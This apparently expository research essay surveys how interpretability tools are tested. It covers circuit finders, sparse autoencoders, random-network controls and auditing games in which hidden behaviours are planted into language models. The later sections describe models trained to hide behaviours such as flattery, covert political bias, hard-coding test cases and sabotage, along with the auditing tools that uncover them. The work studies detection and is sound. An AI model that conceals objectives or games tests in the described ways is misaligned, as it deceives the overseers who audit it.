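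Their results are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than they appear. Removing the smaller circuit from the full model cut accuracy to 46 percent, about chance, even though 93 percent of the other circuit's connections remained. So the other circuit was not a complete backup. The 11 connections common to all twenty circuits were also enough on their own to get the right name more than 90 percent of the time, which suggests that the circuits share an important core. Chen and colleagues reply that no connection in this core is indispensable, because they found circuits without its three main connections when they treated the task's two sentence patterns separately. But on the combined task, circuits without those three connections got only 52 percent right.

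Some of the variety may come from a lenient test. Chen and colleagues used a different search method and found that the lowest overlap between two runs was 6 percent when circuits only had to choose the right name and 34 percent when they had to match the model's full output. They attribute the extra overlap to connections needed for the full output but not for the task. Another possibility is that a search through some 32,000 connections can put together a circuit that does the task in a way the intact model doesn't.

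Sometimes a network has several correct circuits for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different variants of the same task. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama 2 has parallel pathways that write the same answer at the same time. InterpBench's strict training discourages such duplication, so a tool's success there is weak evidence of how it would handle a network with several working circuits.

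### Parents, children and rotated directions

Sparse autoencoders can describe the same activations at different levels. Suppose a network represents "dog" with one direction and each of four breeds with another, and all five directions are at right angles to each other. Whenever the text mentions a dog, the dog direction and one breed direction are both active with strength 1. An autoencoder could learn these five directions and use two at a time, or it could learn four combined directions, each the sum of "dog" and one breed, and use one at a time.

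The separate and combined directions both reconstruct the activations perfectly. If every learned direction has length 1, the total strength is 2 with separate directions and √2, or about 1.41, with combined ones, so the standard penalty is lower for the combined directions. Each combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "dog" and with its breed. A tester who required a similarity of 0.8 would conclude that the autoencoder had recovered none of the five planted features. But nothing in these activations shows that "dog" is a separate feature rather than just what the four breeds have in common.

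An autoencoder can also fail the test by learning a feature that is correct but more general than those planted. If the tester planted the four combined directions and the autoencoder had room for only one, it would learn their average, which amounts to "dog". This average has a similarity of 0.79 with each planted direction, which is too low to pass.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study mathematically when autoencoders and related methods recover planted features. They assume that activations are sums of feature directions and that features are so rare that they mostly occur one at a time. The reconstruction error is then approximately zero if and only if

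*w* = *D*(σ(*Ew*))

for every planted direction *w*. Here *E* is the encoder's weight matrix, σ is the function that switches most latents off, and *D* is the decoder.

When there are more latents than features, this equation can have solutions in which no latent matches a planted feature. For example, suppose the planted features point right and up, and three latents point diagonally, one up-right, one down-right and one up-left. If σ sets negative values to zero, the feature that points right equally activates the two latents with a rightward component, and their contributions add up to exactly that feature. The two latents with an upward component reconstruct the other feature in the same way.

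A penalty on total strength would help here, because the diagonal latents need a total strength of 1.41 to represent a feature that a matching latent could represent with 1. But in the dog example, the same penalty favoured the combined directions. Whether sparsity leads an autoencoder to the planted features therefore depends on how the features occur together.

Tang and colleagues also prove that many imperfect solutions, in which one latent responds to several features, can't be improved by slightly changing the encoder alone or by changing the decoder alone. Feature hierarchies make some of these solutions more likely, such as one with a latent for border collies and another for all other dogs. The proof doesn't show that training will get stuck at these solutions, since changing the encoder and decoder together might still help.

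The guarantee that the planted directions are a good solution only bounds their error at *n*²*M*² times the error of a model that always outputs zero, where *n* is the number of features and *M* is the largest overlap between any two. With 1,000 features, the bound is useful only if *M* is below 0.001. Even then, it wouldn't show that training finds the planted directions.

In practice, some designs recovered most of the planted features. Tang and colleagues planted 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 16,000 latents. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka each recovered about 84 or 85 percent of the features with a similarity above 0.95. The standard design recovered none, and its average best similarity was 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. Tying some latents to known features modestly raised TopK's recovery of the other features, from 84.9 to 87.6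 percent, but doing this on a real network would require already knowing some of the right features.

### What a calibrated tool would return

Statisticians call a parameter unidentified when even unlimited data can't determine its value. Suppose two unknown quantities, *a* and *b*, each have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we can measure only their sum, *y*. The correct posterior for *a* has mean *y*/2 and variance ½, however often we measure the sum. Its 90 percent interval extends 1.16 to either side of the mean and contains the true value 90 percent of the time, so the posterior passes simulation-based calibration.

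A program that reports *y*/2 plus or minus 0.1 fits the data equally well, but its interval contains the true value only 11 percent of the time. A calibration check would quickly reveal this problem, but a check of fit would not.

Suppose a tester plants one of 85 equally likely circuits, and no available evidence can distinguish them. A tool that returns a single circuit will be right once in 85 times at best, and a tool that returns a set must include at least 77 circuits for the set to contain the planted one 90 percent of the time. The low recovery score is due to the limits of the evidence, but a tool that returns one circuit without indicating that 84 others fit equally well gives its users false confidence.

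### Ways to score an ambiguous answer

The easiest remedy is to accept equivalent answers. Testers already ignore the order in which an autoencoder lists its directions, and they could also accept a sum of planted features that always occur together. They need to decide which answers count as equivalent before they see the results. If they accept every circuit that reproduces the behaviour, they are measuring only faithfulness and no longer comparing the answer with the planted circuit.

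Coarser comparisons can also create false agreement. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from two networks trained to predict steps in proofs, an ordinary network and a version of it with most weights set to zero. The circuits' attention heads overlapped heavily, but their groups of connections sometimes overlapped barely more than expected by chance. Much of the overlap in heads depended on how the program broke ties, and it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu chose at random among equally scored heads.

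Tools could also return sets of answers, which testers can score for coverage and size. A search that penalises overlap between answers, like the one Chen and colleagues use, may find alternatives that repeated searches on resampled prompts would miss. But no such search is guaranteed to find them all. Nobody can read 45,543 explanations either, so a tool would have to summarise what they have in common.

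Interventions can rule candidates out. Changing *x*₂ alone shows whether the network uses it, which data about *x*₂ and the target cannot show. In the dog example, a researcher could add the "dog" direction without any breed direction and see whether later layers respond as they do to dogs. If they do, that supports treating "dog" as a separate feature, though the network may never have produced such an activation before.

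The usual interventions aren't always enough, since all 159 matches in the XOR network passed them. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements, such as a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out. A tester can also look for an intervention for which two explanations predict different results.

They also consider the more relaxed position that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for familiar inputs. But explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on new ones, and people usually want an explanation of a network because they can't test it on every input it will receive.

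## Controls in which there is nothing to find

Sometimes the right answer is that there is nothing to find. If every case in a test contains planted structure, the test can't show whether a tool would ever give that answer, and it favours tools that report structure everywhere.

Suppose testers plant a feature in 100 sets of synthetic activations and a tool reports it in 90. To interpret that hit rate, the testers also need to run the tool on sets without the feature, which serve as negative controls. If the tool reports the feature in 80 of 100 such sets, a report is almost no evidence that the feature is there. If it reports the feature in only 5, a report is strong evidence, though the chance that it is correct also depends on how common the feature is.

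Ordinary trained networks make poor negative controls because nobody knows what they contain. Researchers have therefore looked for networks that can't have learned anything, and the easiest way to get one is to replace the weights with random numbers.

### Saliency maps of random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran an influential early version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, in 17 stages, starting with the weights nearest the output and continuing until none of the training remained. At each stage they compared the saliency maps with those from the trained network.

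A map of which pixels matter to a network should change a great deal when the network's weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps made from plain gradients did, but maps made by Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed. A user of Guided Backpropagation would have seen a convincing outline of a bird whether or not the network could recognise birds. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

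Integrated Gradients maps stayed similar through many stages of randomisation when the comparison ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, but when it included that sign, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the object's shape remains visible in the map even if the gradient is random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an unchanged map is not always wrong. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to those pixels. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from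 the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

This shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned, although Yona and Greenfeld give only example maps and no success rate. But someone with an ordinary photograph of one object still couldn't tell from the map whether the network had learned anything.

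Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake in an image, the lake can't affect the output whatever happens in the layers above, so a faithful attribution map should leave it out both before and after randomisation.

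The test also rewards noise. One common measure of similarity between two maps, *A* and *B*, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is their covariance within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the parts of the image that each method rated most important and measured the effect on the network's answer, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat several gradient methods that had done better under randomisation.

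An edge detector can pass a recovery test if the planted object has the only edges in the image, and random noise can pass a randomisation test. Each would fail the other test, so testers need to run both.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, each random weight matrix had the same mean and variance as its trained counterpart. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, so that its activations had no stable connection with the text.

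They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each latent from the passages that activated it most. They then gave the language model passages with certain words marked and asked it to judge from the description whether those words had activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The random copies of the smallest models scored relatively low. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) that such scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

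The latents suggest why the scores were so similar. In one network with entirely random weights, the three strongest examples for a latent were all responses to "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark. The language model described the latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds like a concept, but the examples have only a string of letters in common. A random network can have such a latent because each occurrence of a word enters the network as the same list of numbers, which leaves a recognisable trace in the activations.

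Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two kinds of network. For each latent, they worked out the share *p* of its activation that fell on each word (more precisely, each token) and computed the entropy

−Σ *p* log *p*

A latent that responds to only one word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose in later layers, where people expect more abstract features. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

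High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, because the noise control's latents had high entropy too. They responded to many different words, with no pattern that a description could capture. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions well. An average description score doesn't show this difference, because a latent for one word and a latent for an abstract idea can both score highly.

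### Does a random network contain nothing?

A random network may preserve structure from its input. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The same features are active at the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. An autoencoder that found these features would describe the activations correctly.

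Random networks may also create some of this structure. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network and found that the output was easier to reconstruct from a few latents than the noise itself. They do not determine how much each explanation contributes in full-sized transformers. Adebayo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a network's architecture produces useful representations before training, and cite random networks that can help remove noise from photographs.

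Whether a random network is a fair negative control depends on the claim. If researchers claim that a model learned a concept, finding the same evidence in a random copy undermines the claim. If they claim only that the activations contain information about the text, the random copy's activations may contain it too, so the noise control is more suitable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing among several such controls, including partly trained copies and networks with only one block of layers randomised. It also turns the comparison into a statistical test. Applied to probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. For example, if a probe is right 85 percent of the time on a trained network and 70 percent on random copies, training accounts for only 15 of the 35 percentage points by which the probe beats a coin flip.

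### Random directions in place of learned ones

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and put the random numbers in the autoencoder instead. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2, along with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** a fixed random projection determines what each latent responds to, and only its threshold and direction can change.
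- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives averages over three training runs of the BatchTopK design, with about 160 latents active at a time. The probing column gives the accuracy of sparse probing with a single latent. For causal editing, the tester might swap some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

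| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

When a language model described the latents, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability, probing and editing.

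That claim is somewhat too strong, because it rests on comparing the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each score. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained autoencoder on probing but does much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing but is further behind on probing than the frozen decoder is.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but it can still turn a long way towards one. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 cuts the possible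 gain to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the looser limit.

Across three layers of two language models, a fully trained autoencoder scored significantly better than a frozen one in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, a difference that isn't significant could still be real. When the probe could use five latents instead of one, the trained version beat the best baseline in all six settings, by 3 to 8 percent.

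Some of the overlap may also come from noisy scores. Chanin took one autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma 2, scored it five times, and estimated that two single probing scores must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable. In a newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, a difference of 0.004 is enough. That version might separate trained autoencoders from random baselines more clearly.

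Variance explained separated the two in all 30 comparisons, as expected, because training minimises reconstruction error and freezing part of the autoencoder makes that error harder to reduce. The tests on synthetic data showed that an autoencoder can explain much of the variance with the wrong directions.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on every score. That seems sensible, and it requires no planted answer. They also conclude that TopK's good recovery on synthetic data was an artefact, on the grounds that frozen versions of TopK score well on Gemma too. That goes too far, because if the scores can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, they can't show whether TopK found the right directions.

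### Output that barely depends on the network

Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs resembles the statistical program that always returns the prior. The output of each barely depends on what is being studied, yet it can look right on average. Including the likelihood in the check reveals the statistical program's failure because it makes the check depend on the particular dataset.

A tester with planted answers can do something similar by also comparing each output with the answers planted in other networks. Suppose the circuits returned by a circuit finder overlap on average by 0.60 with the circuit planted in the network it examined, and by 0.55 with the circuits planted in other networks. Most of its score then comes from what the planted circuits have in common, such as a tendency to use early layers. A finder that ignored the network and always returned the most common connections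 might do almost as well. Only the difference of 0.05 shows that the finder's output depends on the network it examined.

### Could the test have found anything?

A negative result needs a control as well. The editing score used by Korznikov and colleagues averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing should get about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. In two of the three layers they tested, fully trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53. In one of those two layers, a frozen autoencoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.49. The score could hardly have separated trained autoencoders from random ones in these layers, because even the trained ones barely edited anything.

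A positive control is a case that contains the structure a test is meant to detect, so a working test should find it. One example is running a proxy score on a perfect oracle. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case from a real language model in which the positive control failed.

The project studied how models decide to refuse requests. One question was whether the direction that separates refusing from complying lies in a "moral subspace", the three-dimensional space spanned by directions for moral content. The test projects a direction *v* onto the subspace and measures how much of its length remains:

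‖*Pv*‖ / ‖*v*‖

The score is 1 for a direction inside the subspace and 0 for one at right angles to it. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions that varied in the same way as the model's activations and set the threshold at the score that only 5 percent of them exceeded.

For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last token before the reply, the threshold was 0.557. When Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and projected it onto the space spanned by the others, the scores were only 0.40 to 0.47. The moral directions themselves would therefore have failed the test, so a score below the threshold could not show that the refusal direction lay outside the moral subspace or that refusal has little to do with morality.

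The test failed because the activations at that token vary in few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here each λ is the variance along one of the main directions of variation. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6. At this token the ratio was 14.7. A three-dimensional subspace captures about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of a typical random direction's length, which makes real members hard to distinguish from random directions. At the last token of the request, the ratio was about 63, and the same calculation gives 0.22. The moral directions did pass the test at positions within the request.

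### Thresholds that nothing can pass

The random directions can also make a test useless. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounts for 59 percent of the variance in the activations, and in Llama-3.1-8B one accounts for 32 percent. Random directions drawn to match those activations nearly all point the same way. When Reblitz-Richardson used them to set a threshold for the cosine similarity between two directions, the threshold was 0.995 for Qwen and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.26 for OLMo-3, so almost no pair of directions in Qwen could count as unusually similar. A null is the set of results expected when there is nothing to find, and Reblitz-Richardson calls a null like this saturated.

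The main remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation before drawing the random directions. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 for Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 for Llama. On OLMo-3, which didn't have the problem, the correction rightly left the test's conclusion unchanged.

The correction can also reduce real differences. In one test of the refusal direction, the score with the correction was 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. Removing the few largest dimensions instead gave a score of 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. The two remedies gave opposite results, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that a test at a different position or with a different prompt format was needed.

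All this evidence comes from one research programme, and each problem appeared in only one or two of its four models. The programme's rule of thumb is to distrust any position with a low participation ratio, but following it would also have meant rejecting a test that worked. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was low, but the known moral directions scored 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48. Running the positive control is therefore safer than relying on the ratio.

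Reblitz-Richardson can list only the errors that someone noticed. One appeared in a published paper, which reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Correcting for the size of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2. A fresh rereading after publication revealed the mistake, and it remains unclear whether the recommended controls would have revealed it earlier.

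## Behaviours planted by fine-tuning, and how far they resemble natural ones

An auditing game tests whether a tool helps someone discover what a language model does. One team trains a hidden behaviour into the model. An investigator who doesn't know the behaviour then tries to identify it, sometimes with the tool and sometimes without. The difference in success rates measures how much the tool helps.

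### AuditBench

Early auditing games used human investigators, and in one of them three of four teams worked out a model's hidden objective. But people can audit a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator, since it can start from scratch each time.

The benchmark has 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B and trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each model has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a particular context. Examples are leaning towards Russia's interests when discussing policy and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

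Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations of PRISM-4 in which testers observed the behaviour. These models began to show the behaviour even though the documents only described it.

Many of the models then confessed when asked, which would have made the game too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues collected the confessions and rewrote them to remove the revealing parts. They further trained half the models only to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They trained the other half to avoid the original confessions as well, using a method called KTO, and these models concealed their planted behaviours better.

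The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. Each tool went through 16 audits of every model, or 896 in all. The table gives some of the success rates:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
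| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, outside any conversation, and prefilling forces the first words of its answer. Both are black-box tools, meaning they need no access to activations. The investigator gained nothing from them until a helper model wrote many varied prompts for it. One reason is that the investigator rarely used them. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it.

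White-box tools read or change a model's activations. Besides sparse autoencoders, Sheshadri and colleagues tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also tested the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into likely next words, and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Steering toward honesty hurt the investigation because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

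Sometimes a white-box tool made a large difference. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. Prefilling with a helper model, which needs no access to activations, worked in 15.

### What the success rates measure

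A success rate depends on the investigator as well as the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming in the model's activations, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

A tool's implementation matters just as much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new version of honesty steering that extracts the honesty direction from different data and applies it differently. On the document-trained models, investigators found 83 to 91 percent of the behaviours with the new version, 35 to 39 percent with the original, and 42 to 44 percent with neither. AuditBench's poor result for honesty steering therefore applies only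 to the version it tested.

Another new method trains an add-on that makes models describe what they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59 percent success rate for it, against 53 percent for the next-best method. AuditBench's own figure for text completion with a helper is 58 percent, so the lead may be only one percentage point. With 14 behaviours in the benchmark, a lead that small means very little, however many times the investigator repeats each audit.

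An agent with ten guesses can also succeed by luck. If it never looked at the model but always guessed flattery, deference, self-promotion and emotional manipulation, it would succeed on 4 of the 14 behaviours (29 percent). The real investigator wasn't doing this, since it identified deference in only 17 of 64 conversational audits of the deferential models. But reporting this kind of baseline would help readers interpret the 35.5 percent success rate.

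Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included controls without one when they tested Anthropic's auditing methods in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't been trained in concealment, however, and two controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged 78 percent of harmless models would still clear both 5 percent of the time.

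The best negative control is probably a model with the same fine-tuning minus the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five pairs of models. Both models in a pair train on the same user prompts, one with misaligned answers and the other with good ones. A tool that only detects recent fine-tuning would flag both models in a pair.

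### How the planting method changed the difficulty

In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents and then with SFT, but only 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the latter group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and the best tool did only 2.1 percentage points better. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the KTO models.

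Text completion with a helper succeeded on 87 percent of audits of document-trained models with SFT and 83 percent of those with KTO. The tool prompts models to continue documents, and these models were trained to continue documents about PRISM-4's misbehaviour, so the results are less impressive than they sound.

The document-trained models sometimes reveal their hidden behaviour without any encouragement. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined smaller versions, made from Qwen 3 14B, without the instruction to act as PRISM-4, the fictional assistant. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2 percent mentioned PRISM-4 or its maker. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41 percent were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. This implies that around 3 in 100 completions revealed the behaviour when the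 prompt had nothing to do with it. For example, when asked what inspired the author of a book, the flattering model credited PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

An AuditBench author replied that the Qwen models had played little part in the benchmark and that the main results came from Llama. This is a weaker answer to Arcadia Alignment's complaint about the leaks than to its complaint that the Qwen models had partly lost the ability to reason before answering. Another commenter described a tool that ranks a model's completions by how much more likely they are under that model than under a trusted one. Using the top-ranked completions, an auditor reportedly found 73 percent of AuditBench's behaviours. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training presumably wouldn't have been trained on thousands of reports about its own deception, so a tool that works by drawing out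 such reports could fail on it completely.

Whether a model will explain itself also affects which tools seem useful. *Pando* (2026) fine-tunes 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following randomly drawn decision trees over ten pieces of information. Some of the models also learn to explain their decisions faithfully, some learn to explain them unfaithfully, and some give no explanation. When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. This benchmark comes closer than AuditBench to having a prior in the statistical sense because it draws its rules at random from a stated family, though that family contains only small decision trees.

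### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on one subject is unlike the training that AI companies give their products. As Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, pointed out, most of the model's behaviour lies outside the training examples, so nothing in the training keeps it normal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how visible the effects can be. Their method needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, but none of the fine-tuning data:

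1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts. For position *j*, this gives δⱼ = mean(*h*ⱼ, fine-tuned − *h*ⱼ, original).
3. Translate δⱼ into words. One way is the logit lens. Another, called Patchscope, inserts a multiple of δⱼ into a prompt that consists of words repeating themselves, and records which word the model then produces.
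4. Add a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests. The multiple is the largest one that leaves the answers coherent.
5. Give the words and answers to an AI agent, which proposes what the fine-tuning was about and can test its ideas by questioning both models.

One of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began "Triple the risk to make returns?" and went on to recommend high-growth stocks.

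They tested the method on 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Using the activation differences and five questions per model, the agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 30 of the 33, or 91 percent. An agent that could only talk to the models identified 39 percent with fifty questions. The agent with the activation differences reached 82 percent even without asking any questions.

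Identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning is an easy standard to meet. For the model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the answer "cakes" was enough. The agent with access to activation differences got most of the details right for 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the agent without them.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by expecting baking everywhere, including at the start of a news article. To test this, they removed the part of the change that lies along the average difference, replacing each fine-tuned activation with

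*h*(fine-tuned) − *P*(*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original))

where *P* keeps only the component along δⱼ. The models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two of the three models tested also predicted ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the shift was a harmful habit. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on web text, but replacing other directions harmed it about as much. For these comparisons, the researchers used differences between the activations at random pairs of positions, since a completely random direction may be one that the network ignores.

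The cat-loving model fits the explanation less neatly. Its training data contained only numbers, and the method still found cats.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The traces of narrow training remained readable even in comparison with the model from before chat training, so they were stronger than everything chat training had added. A tool that reads activation differences may therefore do very well on planted behaviours but detect almost nothing in a model whose behaviour arose from broad training.

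### Seven ways to plant one behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much a tool's success depends on how the behaviour is planted. They planted three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. Most of their models come from OLMo 2 1B, whose training data is all public.

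That openness let Szablewski and colleagues use an unusually realistic method. OLMo's training included a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model is trained on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In the method they call integrated DPO, they reran this stage with part of the data changed to fit the behaviour, so the model learned it along with everything else. The other six methods fine-tune the finished model, using DPO, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

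A model that talks about submarines twice as often will be easier to detect, whatever its training. AuditBench doesn't control for how often a behaviour appears. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the seven versions showed each behaviour about equally often, nearly always within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. Outside the intended contexts, the behaviour appeared in only 0.14 percent of answers on average. They also checked that an AI investigator couldn't identify the behaviour from ordinary answers, and excluded the document-trained submarine models because the investigator often could identify theirs.

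They then applied four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for how representations change between layers. They also tried sparse autoencoders but found too little signal to include them in the main comparison.

The same behaviour, at the same strength, could be easy or hard to find depending on how the model had learned it. No ranking of the seven training methods held across all three behaviours. Some rankings, such as those for Italian food, carried over from OLMo to Gemma 3 1B, but those for cake baking didn't. The most consistent result was that behaviours trained with integrated DPO were the hardest or second-hardest for activation oracles and steering to find in essentially every comparison, though the logit lens did better on them for Italian food.

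When Szablewski and colleagues retrained submarine models on synthetic data instead of data from outside sources, the behaviour became harder to find at the same strength. Shuffling the order of the training data changed little, which suggests that differences like this aren't just noise. But they tested shuffling only on the cake-baking models, where the tools found little, so scores were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to vary.

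The largest effect came from distillation, in which a clean "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" that has the behaviour. The students were built on a different base model from their teachers, because a student can otherwise absorb traits from its teacher through data that seem unrelated to them. The table shows how often activation oracles led an investigator to the right behaviour:

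| Models | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO teachers | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which leaves its own mark on the model. A student trained only on its teacher's normal writing would pick up the behaviour without that mark. They recommend distilled models as test cases that are difficult and take few resources to make. The main advantage of distilled models is that the tools fail on them, but that doesn't make them realistic. Integrated DPO has a better claim to realism because it imitates a real stage of training.

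All these models are small and their behaviours are trivial, so the percentages probably won't carry over to deception in a large model. Even so, a tool's score can change so much when only the training recipe changes that a score from one recipe is poor evidence about any other, or about behaviours that arise naturally. The tools also generally did best when they could compare a model with its original version, and many deployed models have no suitable original.

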